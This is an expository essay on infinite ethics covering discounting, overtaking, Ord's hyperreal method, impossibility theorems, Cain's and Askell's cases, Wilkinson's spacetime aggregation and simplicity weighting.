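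Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist, rejected pure time preference in a 1928 paper on saving. He thought that preferring one generation to another could come "merely from the weakness of the imagination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) credits that paper with a framework for asking how much a nation should invest for the future. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the previous generation, had also held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey had taken a different view in a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*. He said that he pictured the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value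 at compound interest.

Someone can reject pure time preference and still discount money. Economists often write the discount rate for goods as

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

where δ is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, *r* is still 2 per cent, because a dollar does less for someone richer. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys this equation and the arguments for and against a positive δ. The choice of rate matters enormously over long periods. A benefit worth a million dollars in 200 years is worth about 137,000 dollars today at 1 per cent and about 390 at 4 per cent. The economist Millner traces such gaps partly to moral disagreements that he thinks are hard to resolve.

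The chance of extinction is another reason to discount the future, even without pure time preference. If a civilisation has the same chance of ending every year, its later years are less likely to happen, and weighting them by their probability works like a discount factor. But this doesn't rule out infinite totals. Ord points out that if the yearly risk, or hazard rate *h*, is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum, the expected length of the future is infinite. This is because the expected length for a given *h* is 1/*h*, and the average of 1/*h* over an interval that starts at zero is infinite. An economist who is sure that the future is finite may therefore still need a method for infinite totals.

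The best argument for pure time preference may be that, without it, a generation could be required to make a huge sacrifice for tiny but endless gains. Suppose a generation can give up a million units to make every later day, forever, better by 0.001. Under the overtaking criterion, it should accept, because the total gains exceed the loss after a billion days, or about 2.7 million years. With a discount factor of 0.9999 a day, all the gains together are worth about 10 units, so the generation can refuse. Ord answers that accepting would be better, and praiseworthy, but that morality may permit a generation to choose the worse option. This keeps the ranking impartial between generations and instead limits what morality can demand. That seems more natural, since a generation that refuses does so because the sacrifice is too large, and is unlikely to say that people born later matter less.

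### Equal treatment and continuity

In that trade, the generation should accept any daily gain above zero, however small. But if the gain is exactly zero, the trade is a pure loss of a million units. The ranking therefore jumps when the gain goes from tiny to zero. A *continuous* ranking has no such jumps. Suppose every stream in a sequence is exactly as good as some stream *x*, and the largest gap between these streams and *y* for any generation shrinks to zero along the sequence. A continuous ranking then treats *y* as exactly as good as *x*.

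In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that no complete and transitive ranking of endless streams can be continuous in this sense, satisfy Pareto and treat generations equally by finite anonymity. (A complete ranking compares every pair of streams, and a transitive one puts *x* above *z* whenever it puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*.)

An example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose generation 1 has 0, and a thousand later generations have 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on up to 1. If generation 1 gets 1 and each of the thousand moves down a step, the same values have been reassigned among a finite number of generations, so finite anonymity makes the result exactly as good as the original. The result is also within 0.001, for every generation, of a stream in which generation 1 rises to 1 and no other generation's value changes. Now suppose the original stream contains infinitely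 many such sequences, with steps that shrink toward zero. Making the same change with a later sequence instead gives a result that is still exactly as good as the original, and can be as close as we like to the stream in which only generation 1's value changes. Continuity then implies that this stream is exactly as good as the original, but Pareto implies that it is better.

Discounting gives up equal treatment and keeps continuity, at least when there is a limit on how good a day can be, whereas overtaking keeps equal treatment and gives up continuity. Losing continuity seems easier to accept, because an endless series of tiny gains really is different from no gains.

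In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no real-valued utility function, continuous or not, can represent a complete ranking of streams that satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. Anyone who wants to keep both principles and score every stream needs a number system larger than the reals.

### Giving an endless life a number

Ord takes these numbers from the hyperreals. For an endless stream of value, his method has three steps.

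1. Replace the stream by its list of running totals. For 1, 1, 1, ... this is 1, 2, 3, ....
2. Treat the whole list as one number. An ordinary number such as 5 is the list 5, 5, 5, ..., and the list 1, 2, 3, ... is an infinite number called ω. To add or multiply two numbers, add or multiply their lists entry by entry.
3. Compare two lists by looking at where they agree or differ. They stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its list is higher at a large set of positions.

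The stream 0, 1, 1, 1, ... has running totals 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., each one less than the corresponding entry of ω. The stream is therefore worth ω − 1, and the difference of 1 is the unit lost on the first day of the life. A reader of Ord's forum post about the paper suspected that changing a later person's value to 0 would make no difference, so that 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + ... would still be ω. Ord replied that the running totals are then 1, 1, 2, 3, ..., which are also one less than those of ω from the second position on, so this sum is ω − 1 as well.

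This works because the list contains running totals. Bostrom first tries using the stream itself as the list, but this fails because changing finitely many entries of a list does not change which number it stands for. The immortal could then gain a million units on day 1 without changing the value of their life. With running totals, a gain on one day raises every later entry. Marcus Pivato had explored the same approach to streams of utility in a 2008 working paper.

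Step 3 needs a rule for which sets of positions are large. Any set that misses only finitely many positions must be large, and so must any set that contains a large set. The overlap of two large sets must also be large. For every set of positions, exactly one of the set and its complement must be large. A collection of large sets that meets these conditions is called a *free ultrafilter*. There are many free ultrafilters, and they differ in which sets are large. For example, the set of odd positions is large in some of them, and the set of even positions is large in the rest.

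The values of the immortal's two lives depend on the ultrafilter. On even days, the steady life's running total is 2.5 times the number of days, and on odd days it is half a unit more than that. The steady life is therefore worth 2.5ω if the even positions are large and 2.5ω + 0.5 if the odd ones are. The uneven life is worth 2ω or 2ω + 2, respectively. The steady life is ahead by either ω/2 or ω/2 − 1.5, so it is infinitely better on every ultrafilter.

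Some comparisons depend entirely on the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose one life has days worth 3, 2, 3, 2, ... and another has days worth 2, 3, 2, 3, .... The first life's running total is 1 unit ahead after every odd day and level after every even day. The first life is therefore better by 1 if the set of odd days is in the ultrafilter, and the two lives are equally good if the set of even days is.

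| Method | Steady or uneven life? | Steady or swapped life? | Is an extra unit on day 1 better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences | Not ranked | Not ranked | Yes |
| Overtaking | Steady | Not ranked | Yes |
| Discount factor *d* | Steady if *d* is above 0.5 | Steady for every *d* | Yes |
| Patient limit | Steady | Steady | Yes |
| Long-run average | Steady | Tie | No difference |
| Hyperreals, one ultrafilter | Steady | Steady or tie | Yes |
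| Hyperreals, all ultrafilters | Steady | Not ranked | Yes |

Ord considers three ways to handle this dependence: call such values undefined, pick one ultrafilter and use its values, or accept only claims that are true on every ultrafilter. He adopts the third. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is either −ω/2 or ω/2 + ½, depending on the ultrafilter. Under Ord's policy, it is definitely infinite in size and smaller than ω, but there is no fact about whether it is positive.

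Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them counted the odd positions as large, that sum would have an average value of ¼, which several established methods for divergent sums also give. The same averaging would put the steady life half a unit above the swapped one. The patient limit gives the same lead, because the steady life's discounted lead is 1/(1 + *d*), which approaches ½ as *d* approaches 1. But nobody has yet defined the average properly, and he leaves it as a possibility.

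If a ranking must hold on every ultrafilter, one stream is better than another exactly when it overtakes it, meaning that it stays ahead from some day on. A stream that does so leads on all but finitely many days, and such a set of days is large under every ultrafilter. A stream that does not is level or behind on infinitely many days, and that set is large under some ultrafilter, so the ranking fails there.

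The immortal therefore learns nothing new about which life to choose, but she does learn how much better it is, which she needs to know if there is any uncertainty. Suppose she can have the uneven life for certain, or a gamble that gives her the steady life with probability *p* and otherwise a life worth 0 every day. The uneven life is worth about 2ω and the gamble about 2.5*p*ω, so the gamble is better if *p* is above 0.8. She could get the same cutoff by applying overtaking to the expected value of each day, but overtaking by itself only ranks streams whose values are certain, so she would need a separate argument for using expected values. The hyperreals can also distinguish sizes of infinity below ω. A life with one good day on each square-numbered day and nothing in between would be worth about √ω, and the physicist Freeman Dyson's scheme of ever longer hibernations yields even less.

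### What nobody can write down

Overtaking leaves some pairs unranked. A chosen ultrafilter ranks every pair, but nobody can specify one. Work by Zame and by the economist Luc Lauwers shows that any ranking of endless streams that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings of this kind exist. He began with an incomplete ranking, in which one stream is better than another if Pareto favours it after some finite rearrangement, and then used a general theorem to extend the ranking to all pairs. That theorem relies on the *axiom of choice*, which says that for any family of non-empty sets one can pick a member from each, even if there is no rule for picking. The proof shows that a complete ranking exists without producing one.

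Zame proves that this is unavoidable. His key step is to show that no such ranking is *measurable*. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides the value of each day in each of two lives, with heads worth 1 and tails worth 0. If the ranking were measurable, there would be a definite probability that the first life is better than the second. Zame derives a contradiction from assuming that this probability exists.

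Finite anonymity means that swapping finitely many tosses doesn't change the ranking, and by a theorem of probability, events unaffected by such swaps have probability 0 or 1. The two lives come from identical procedures, so neither can be better with probability 1. They must then be equally good with probability 1, which means some particular life ties with almost every random life. Reversing the toss for day 1 gives a life that is just as random, so it too should tie with that particular life. But by Pareto, changing day 1 makes the life better or worse, so it can't tie with the same life both before and after.

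Without the full axiom of choice, one cannot prove that non-measurable sets of real numbers exist. Zame uses this result from set theory to show that the weaker axioms sufficient for nearly all of economics are not enough to prove that a complete ranking with these properties exists. Even with the axiom of choice, no ranking defined by a formula can be proved to have them. Lauwers reached a similar result using infinite combinatorics.

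Zame's paper also contains a mistake, which does not affect these results. He claimed that any ranking that treats generations equally fails to rank almost all pairs strictly. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to the paper of the same name, gives a counterexample that ranks almost all pairs strictly and also satisfies Pareto. Zame had added two sets as if they were measurable, which in general they are not. His other proofs do this only with sets he has assumed to be measurable, so they are valid. The counterexample uses the same kind of extension theorem as Svensson's ranking, so nobody can write it down either.

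The theorem is about ranking all possible streams, but the immortal only has to rank two. If an agent's real options tend to look like hers, overtaking will usually be enough. The theorem is a more serious problem for an economist who wants to prove that one policy is best among all feasible ones, which is why Koopmans wanted a complete ordering.

### Why a delay makes things worse

Suppose the immortal's days would be worth 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., but she can add a neutral day worth 0 at the start, making the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, .... On Ord's method, the delayed life is worse by ω, an infinite amount, even though she still gets every good day, each one day later. Someone who rejects pure time preference might expect the two lives to be equally good.

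Ord argues that this follows from Pareto. The stream 0, 1, 2, 3, ... is also what she would get if she kept the original schedule and lost 1 unit every day. Under Pareto, this loss makes her life worse. A method that uses only the value of each day must also treat the delay as worse, because the delay and the daily loss produce the same numbers.

The loss from delay is smaller when the days are not improving. If she puts a neutral day in front of the steady life, the running totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 10, ... instead of 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, .... The undelayed life is ahead by alternately 3 and 2 units, so the loss is 3 or 2, depending on the ultrafilter. For a life whose daily value shrinks towards zero, such as 1, ½, ¼, ..., the loss is infinitesimal.

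Penalizing delay is different from pure time preference. Every day has full weight in these sums, and swapping the values of day 1 and day 1,000,000 changes nothing. The delayed life ranks lower because, by any given date, the person has lived one day less of it. This may not fully satisfy someone who thinks that an endless life has no last day to lose. But avoiding the penalty would mean giving up Pareto, and it is hard to argue that an immortal who loses something every day is no worse off.

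### Limits of the method, and replies

Ord lists several problems with his own theory besides its dependence on an ultrafilter. One, which he calls the grid problem, is that when value accrues continuously, the method uses only the running total at whole-number times. If a life's total rose and fell back to zero within every day, every total the method used would be zero. There is also no principled reason to add up to ω instead of some other infinite number, such as 2ω. Ord suggests that this choice may be a convention, like choosing one platinum rod to define the metre. Similarly, when value grows without limit as time approaches some finite moment, the sum has to stop an infinitesimal distance before that moment, and nothing determines which infinitesimal to use.

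Summing over days up to day ω also includes too much. Each of the immortal's days has a finite number, but the sum includes days with infinite numbers, such as those between ω/2 and ω. Stopping at ω/2 would still cover all her actual days, and there is no smallest infinite number at which to stop.

The method can't add up infinitely many infinite values. If each day of a life were worth ω, the natural total would be ω × ω = ω². But the stream 1, 3, 5, 7, ... is also worth ω², because its running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., even though it is worse on every day. Ord suggests growing a region in all directions at once instead of completing one infinite sum and then starting another. He doesn't offer a way to value a single indivisible thing of infinite worth, or to handle choices with infinitely many options. He also accepts that the theory gives any real chance of an infinite reward priority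 over finite goods.

Applying the theory to space requires choosing a starting point, because physical space has no equivalent of a life's first day. An example from Bostrom, which also works for a life without beginning or end, shows that this choice can determine whether the total is infinitely good or infinitely bad. If the days of such a life are worth ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., counting outwards from the day worth −1 gives totals of −1, −3, −5, ..., so the life is worth −2ω + 1. Counting outwards from the day worth 1 gives 2ω − 1.

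Readers of Ord's 2025 forum post also questioned his use of expected value. Maximising expected utility is usually justified by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which assumes a continuity axiom about probabilities (a different condition from Diamond's). If *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* must be exactly as good as *B*. The axiom fails if *A* is an endless good life, *B* is one good day and *C* is nothing, because any ordinary chance of *A* then beats *B*. Ord replied that the axiom is plainly false in such cases, and that he expects a version of the theorem with hyperreal values to survive, though this would need careful checking. Another reader sketched a proof that a wide class of methods for combining people's welfare can be represented by adding up hyperreal numbers. The sketch assumes that every population has an opposite that exactly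 cancels it, which not everyone would accept.

In 2026 the theory reached a wider audience. Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, wrote that Ord's paper had largely relieved his worries about infinite worlds. He still had doubts about the theory's dependence on order and on a starting point in space, but came to think that both follow from rejecting one-to-one pairing as a measure of size. Rearranging a stream, or counting from a different place, pairs its members off one to one, so if a theory avoids paralysis by rejecting such pairings, rearrangement should be expected to make a difference. Ord added in an email that mathematics education has misled people's intuitions here by teaching them that infinity plus one is infinity. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) reproduced a comment by the writer Scott Alexander, who was also impressed but noted that nothing settles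 which ultrafilter to use. Bostrom had raised this worry earlier, along with the possible defence that the theory is indeterminate in cases where people's intuitions are also unclear.

A commenter on Schmied's essay objected that on such a theory one might improve the world by making everyone worse off and moving them around. Bostrom's example of a hotel with infinitely many rooms shows how. At first every third guest is happy, so the rooms contain 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, .... There are infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many others, so they can swap rooms until the pattern is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, .... Suppose everyone then loses 0.1. Each group of three rooms now contains 1.7 units, compared with 1 before, and the running total is higher from the second room on. If rooms are the locations of value, the world has improved, although every guest is worse off. This is a serious problem for applying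 the method to populations. It is much less serious when the rooms represent days in an immortal's life, because the immortal would get two good days in three instead of one and would have more well-being to look back on at almost any date.

Another commenter compared 1, −1, 2, −2, ... with −1, 1, −2, 2, .... The running totals are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ... and −1, 0, −2, 0, −3, 0, .... If the ultrafilter counts the even positions as large, both streams are worth 0, and if it counts the odd positions as large, they are infinitely far apart. Adding a neutral day to the start of both streams reverses this. The commenter complained that a theory meant to avoid discounting had turned a small difference in timing into an infinite difference in value, whereas discounting would give a finite one. The complaint is fair against someone who commits to one ultrafilter. Ord's preferred policy avoids the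 problem by leaving the streams unranked, with or without the added day, as overtaking does. An agent who wants a definite choice between them therefore needs some other reason.

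## Suffering that spreads forever: counting people, moments or states of the world

Suppose infinitely many immortal people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all start out happy. On day 1, person 1 becomes miserable forever. On day 2, person 2 does, and so on without end. A happy day is worth 1 and a miserable day −1. The philosopher James Cain described a case of this kind in 1995. In the reverse world, everyone starts out miserable, and on day *n* person *n* becomes happy forever. Someone choosing which world will exist can compare them day by day or person by person.

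| Spreading suffering | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Person 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The table for spreading happiness has every sign reversed. Each column shows one day. On any given day, infinitely many people are happy and finitely many are miserable in the world where suffering spreads, whereas those numbers are swapped in the world where happiness spreads. If days are the locations of value, every day is better in the world where suffering spreads, so that world is better by the Pareto principle.

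Each row shows one life. In the world where suffering spreads, Person 4 has three good days and then endless misery. In the other, they have three bad days and then endless happiness. Only the length of the opening period differs from person to person. If people are the locations, the world where happiness spreads is better by the Pareto principle.

Using smaller locations, such as one person on one day, does not settle which world is better. At every location, one world is then better than the other by 2. Each world is better at infinitely many locations, so the sum of the differences depends on the order in which we add them.

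Finite pieces of the table show where the conflict comes from. A piece with 1,000 people and 10 days contains 9,945 happy person-days and 55 miserable ones. A piece with 10 people and 1,000 days contains 45 happy ones and 9,955 miserable ones. Adding up either piece by rows or by columns gives the same total, so counting by people and counting by days never conflict in a finite world. But the full table has no shape that makes it more like one piece than the other.

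### The case for counting people

Anyone who had to live in one of Cain's worlds, whatever their number, would have reason to choose the one where happiness spreads. That is strong evidence for counting people. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Askell (2018) argues at length that Pareto should apply to people, however they are arranged in space and time.

The conflict can arise even when no one lives forever and only finitely many people are alive at any time. *Infinite Utility* (Jonsson 2021) describes a world called Ordeal, in which one person is born in each period and lives for two periods, a bad one followed by a better one.

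| Ordeal | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −2 | 4 | | | 2 |
| Person 2 | | −8 | 16 | | 8 |
| Person 3 | | | −32 | 64 | 32 |
| Person 4 | | | | −128 | 128 |
| Everyone alive | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | |

Person 4 gets 256 in period 5. Every life is well worth living, yet the total in every period is negative. Someone who counts by periods has to rank Ordeal below a world where everyone has 0 throughout, and Jonsson considers this a decisive objection to counting by periods.

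Counting people looks less secure in a case adapted from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. One person at a time lives in a room, and when she dies the next person takes her place, forever. The lives can last 100 years at 10 units a year, or 1,000 years at 9 units a year. Long lives give each person 9,000 units instead of 1,000, but each year is worse. In the first 10,000 years, the room would house either 100 short-lived people with a total of 100,000 units or 10 long-lived people with a total of 90,000. With long lives, person 11 has to wait until year 10,001 instead of year 1,001. The wait doesn't affect the person-by-person comparison, because everyone on the endless list eventually gets a turn.

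### Why most infinite worlds become incomparable

Pareto over people applies only when nobody is worse off. Askell shows that it cannot be extended very far. She combines it with three other axioms:

- Transitivity, applied to the relation "at least as good as".
- The permutation principle: for any two worlds, there are two more that look exactly the same, in themselves and in how they relate, except that people have traded places.
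- Qualitativeness: if one world is at least as good as another, the same holds between the copies. Who in particular occupies which place makes no difference.

An argument with four worlds and three infinite groups of people shows how these axioms lead to incomparability.

| Group | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

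Between worlds 1 and 2, infinitely many people go from 1 to 0 and infinitely many go from 0 to 1. The same is true of worlds 3 and 4, so the second pair can be a copy of the first with the people rearranged.

1. Suppose that world 1 is at least as good as world 2.
2. World 2 is better than world 3 by Pareto, because group B does better and nobody does worse.
3. World 3 is at least as good as world 4, because these worlds are copies of worlds 1 and 2.
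4. World 4 is better than world 1 by Pareto, again because of group B.
5. By transitivity, world 1 is better than itself, which is impossible.

So world 1 is not at least as good as world 2. A similar argument shows that world 2 is not at least as good as world 1, so the two are incomparable.

Askell assumes that applying the same reshuffling to two worlds leaves the relation between them unchanged. This is weaker than unrestricted anonymity and, unlike it, is compatible with Pareto. Her axioms together rule out any complete ranking, while Zame and Lauwers showed only that a certain kind of complete ranking cannot be written down explicitly.

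Facts about how people are arranged don't block the argument. If the happy people in world 1 live close together and those in world 2 are far apart, the copies of these worlds have the same arrangements. Askell proves similar results for worlds whose populations overlap partly or not at all. She thinks giving up any of the four axioms is highly undesirable, but also thinks accepting so much incomparability creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible, including for people who reject consequentialism.

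The lifeguard who changes only one life does not face this problem, but few acts with lasting effects change so little. Small changes in when people meet alter which children they conceive, and after a few centuries two possible futures may have nobody in common. Pareto over people then cannot rank those futures, because it works by comparing how the same person fares in each.

### Whoever is born at that time

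Jonsson offers a way to count people without running into this. He adapts an example from Derek Parfit in which a society chooses between conserving a resource and using it up. With one person per period, the values are:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Every later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Depletion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Depletion seems clearly worse. But different people will be born under each policy, so nobody in the depleted future is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Jonsson argues that the person-centred principles in the literature can't rank these two futures.

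His basic locations are "people at times". The phrase "the person born in period 5" can refer to whoever is born then, just as "the winner of the next election" can refer to different candidates. Used this way, it picks out the same location in both futures. Jonsson bases this on Parfit's No Difference View, which holds that it should make no moral difference whether a choice changes who will exist or affects the same people either way. Conservation is then better for the person born in each period from the third on, who has 2 rather than 1, so even a cautious principle that ignores finitely many exceptions favours it. Overtaking gives the same answer, with conservation ahead from period 5.

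Counting "people at times" also gives the right answer in Ordeal, because whoever is born in each period has a good life. Unlike individuals, people at times have a natural order, so methods that rely on running totals can be used again. Jonsson acknowledges that the view can conflict with Pareto over people when the same individuals exist in both futures but are born in a different order. This matters little for policies that change who is conceived. A more important limit is that he assumes one birth per period. In Cain's case, infinitely many people exist from the start, so birth dates do not tell them apart.

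### Counting outward through space and time

Two hypothetical universes each contain infinitely many planets, with 100 people on each planet. In the first, 99 people on each planet are happy (+1) and one is unhappy (−1). In the second, one is happy and 99 are unhappy. Both universes contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people, so they have equal numbers of each when people are counted by one-to-one pairing.

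Value density does distinguish the universes. It is the value in a region divided by the region's size, as the region grows without limit. The density is +98 per planet in the first universe and −98 in the second. But finite changes don't affect it, just as they don't affect the long-run average for an immortal's days, so the lifeguard would again have no reason to save the swimmer.

Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, defends a method that respects both kinds of difference. It treats positions in space and time as the locations of value and adds up differences in a region that expands from a starting point. Wilkinson (2022), in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, states a simple form of it. World *a* is better than world *b* if, for every starting point *p*, there is some distance beyond which

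$$\sum_{x:\,d(x,p)\le r}\bigl(V_a(x)-V_b(x)\bigr)>0$$

for every larger distance *r*. The distance *d* combines space and time as if time were a fourth dimension of space:

$$d^2=\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2+\Delta z^2+\Delta t^2$$

One of his examples compares a world where good lives recur at every date with one where they occur only once. Suppose there is a planet at every whole-number position on an endless line. In the recurring world, each planet has one good life at each of the times 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the other, each planet has one good life at time 0 and none later. Both totals are infinite. Counting outward from one planet at time 0 gives the following numbers of good lives:

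| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring lives | 1 | 4 | 11 | 148 |
| Lives at time 0 only | 3 | 5 | 7 | 21 |

The recurring world is ahead from distance 3 on, and other starting points eventually give the same result. The method does not favour any place, because swapping the values of two points never changes the ranking. It also counts the swimmer's extra years, which remain in the sum however far the region expands.

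Under this method, how people are arranged can matter more than their lives. Suppose planets lie 100 light-years apart on an endless line, each with one inhabitant living a good life, all at the same time. If someone moves the planets to 99 light-years apart, the number of lives within distance *r* rises by about 2*r*/9,900. Beyond about 5 trillion light-years the gain exceeds a billion, and it keeps growing. The method therefore implies that moving the planets would be worth creating any finite number of miserable lives, even if none of the inhabitants noticed the move.

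Askell gives an example in which improving people's lives makes the world worse by this method. Two worlds, Balmy and Blustery, contain the same people, living four to an island on an infinite chain of islands. Three people on each island are happy in Balmy, and only one is in Blustery. But the people can be divided into three infinite groups, with one happy in both worlds, one happy only in Blustery, and one happy in neither. Blustery is then better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody, although any large region contains more happiness in Balmy.

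Wilkinson's main reply is that a view that follows Pareto over people fails more often, because it leaves many realistic choices unranked. He considers this worse than occasional sensitivity to position. Whether he is right depends on how bad the wrong answers are, and the one in Cain's case is particularly bad.

Suppose Cain's people live in a row, one light-hour apart, so that the suffering spreads by one light-hour a day. Wilkinson treats a day as equivalent to 24 light-hours. In a large region centred on the start of the row, the suffering then fills only about 3 per cent of the space-time where people live. The method therefore ranks the world where everyone ends up suffering forever as better. If a day counted as only half a light-hour, the suffering would fill about 70 per cent and the ranking would reverse. The conversion between time and space makes no difference in Wilkinson's own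 examples, but here it determines the ranking, for the same reason that the wide and tall pieces of Cain's table had opposite totals.

The method also requires matching points across worlds. Wilkinson matches them by their position relative to a shared past. For example, the point one metre in front of the agent and one second from now exists whichever option she chooses. This works well for ordinary choices, but if her descendants could create universes with different shapes or numbers of dimensions, there might be no natural way to match points between them.

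### No single order of time

According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time separates two events and about which distant events happen at the same time. No experiment can establish that an observer moving at one particular steady speed is the one at rest. Wilkinson shows that this undermines methods of ranking worlds that depend on when things happen, because these observers can draw the regions differently and so rank the same worlds differently.

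For instance, suppose an agent on Earth can send a ship to the left or to the right at half the speed of light. Whichever ship she sends, its crew and their descendants will have one good year for every year on board, forever. Measured in years and light-years from the launch, these are the good years within a distance of 1,000:

| Observer at rest on | Good years if the right ship goes | Good years if the left ship goes |
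|---|---|---|
| Earth | 774 | 774 |
| The right ship's course | 1,000 | 468 |
| The left ship's course | 468 | 1,000 |

For an observer moving with the right ship, the right ship's lead grows without limit as the region expands, so sending that ship is better. An observer moving with the left ship gets the opposite ranking. From Earth, neither choice is better. Wilkinson considers it absurd for the ranking of worlds to depend on the observer's motion.

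Replacing the distance with the spacetime interval, Δ*t*² − Δ*x*² in these units, can leave no finite running total to compare, even though all observers agree on the interval. The points within a fixed interval of a starting point form a region that stretches forever along the paths of light rays, so it can contain infinitely many lives.

Wilkinson argues that earlier proposals for handling relativity also fail. He uses tools from physics to build a method that ranks worlds the same way for every observer, and he extends it to general relativity, in which matter bends space-time. If he is right that methods insensitive to time can't compare the outcomes of realistic choices, then without his method no theory that ranks worlds by adding up value would be of use in an infinite universe. But the method addresses only the disagreement between observers, and someone who thinks that Blustery is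 better than Balmy will still object to ranking worlds by position at all.

### Better for everyone, worse in every state

A table like Cain's can also use states of the world instead of days. Suppose a lottery picks the number *n* with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. Person *n* then gains 2ⁿ⁺¹ units and everyone else loses 1. The alternative is to leave everyone at 0.

| | State 1 (chance ½) | State 2 (¼) | State 3 (⅛) | Later states | Expected value |
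|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Person 2 | −1 | 8 | −1 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Person 3 | −1 | −1 | 16 | −1 | 1.125 |
| Everyone together | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | |

The expected gain of person *n* is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\cdot 2^{n+1}-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\right)=1+\frac{1}{2^n}$$

which is always more than 1. If a prospect is better whenever it is better for each person, a principle known as *ex ante Pareto*, the lottery is better than leaving everyone at 0. But in every state one person has a finite gain and infinitely many people lose 1, so the outcome is infinitely worse. By statewise dominance, the lottery is worse. Tarsney and Wilkinson's lottery in the lifeguard's case had the same structure with the signs reversed, and their sum of value-probability differences ranks neither.

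Earlier methods proposed by Arntzenius and Bostrom do give an answer. Both replace the uncertain value at each location with its expected value, then compare the results as if they were ordinary worlds. This approach favours the lottery and so violates statewise dominance. But an agent who ranks the possible outcomes and follows dominance has to refuse a gamble that everyone involved would accept for themselves.

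*Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) generalises the conflict beyond utilitarianism to many other ways of combining people's interests, and to many decision theories besides expected value theory. Giving extra weight to the worst off, or being averse to risk, therefore does not necessarily avoid the conflict.

A finite version makes the lottery look less attractive. With a million people, and a remote chance that nobody wins, each person's expected gain is the same as before and the expected total gain is about 1,000,001 units. But the prize exceeds everyone else's losses only if the number drawn is 19 or higher, which has a chance of about 1 in 262,000, so people almost certainly end up worse off in total. The case for playing rests on a few enormous, very unlikely prizes. As the population grows, a prize large enough to make up for the losses becomes less likely,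 and with infinitely many people no prize is large enough.

This seems a good reason to side with dominance in the infinite case. Whatever number is drawn, the agent will wish she had refused, and she knows this in advance. But she can't explain her refusal to any particular person in terms of that person's interests, since each of them had better prospects with the lottery. Someone who thinks morality consists in promoting the interests of individuals will find that hard to accept.

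### Weighting people by how easy they are to describe

Both conflicts would disappear if people counted for different amounts and the weights had a finite sum. One proposal, which has circulated more in conversation than in print, bases the weights on simplicity. If the shortest program that picks out a person in the world, written in some chosen programming language, is *k* bits long, that person gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ. With a suitable code for whole numbers, person 1 takes 1 bit and gets a weight of ½, persons 2 and 3 take 3 bits and get ⅛ each, persons 4 to 7 take 5 bits and get 1/32 each, and so on. The groups contribute ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ..., which adds up to 1. A world where everyone has 1 is therefore worth 1, and a world where everyone has 2 is worth 2.

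Supporters of the idea argue that counting possibilities is a poor guide to importance. Suppose someone will toss a coin until it lands tails, and must choose between suffering if this takes more than 20 tosses and suffering if it takes 20 or fewer. Infinitely many results lead to suffering under the first choice and only 20 under the second, but the first is better because its chance of suffering is about one in a million. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only one of the coin's results will happen and the weights are their probabilities. In an infinite universe all the people exist, and someone who is hard to describe suffers as much as anyone else.

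Simplicity weights also rank worlds in ways that are hard to accept. If persons 1, 2 and 3 have welfare 1 and everyone else has −1, the weighted total is ¾ − ¼ = ½, so three happy people outweigh infinitely many unhappy ones. Moving a happy person from room 7 to room 1 makes her count 16 times as much, even if she is the only person in the world. Expanding regions avoid this kind of result when there are only finitely many people. A different programming language would assign different weights, and nothing settles which language is right.

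Like discounting by distance, the weights also fail to guarantee a finite total, because well-being can grow as fast as the weights shrink. A supporter could apply the weights to moments of experience and argue that a single moment can hold only a limited amount of pleasure. That may be true, but the method would then depend on a claim about minds.

When the weights are applied to Cain's case, which world is better depends on the day the spreading starts. If the weight of a person on a day is the person's weight times the day's weight, the world of spreading suffering has a value of −2/7 and the world of spreading happiness has a value of 2/7. If each person's suffering or happiness begins one day later, so that everyone is in their original condition on day 1, the two values are swapped and the world of spreading suffering ranks as better.

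### Caring more about some people than others

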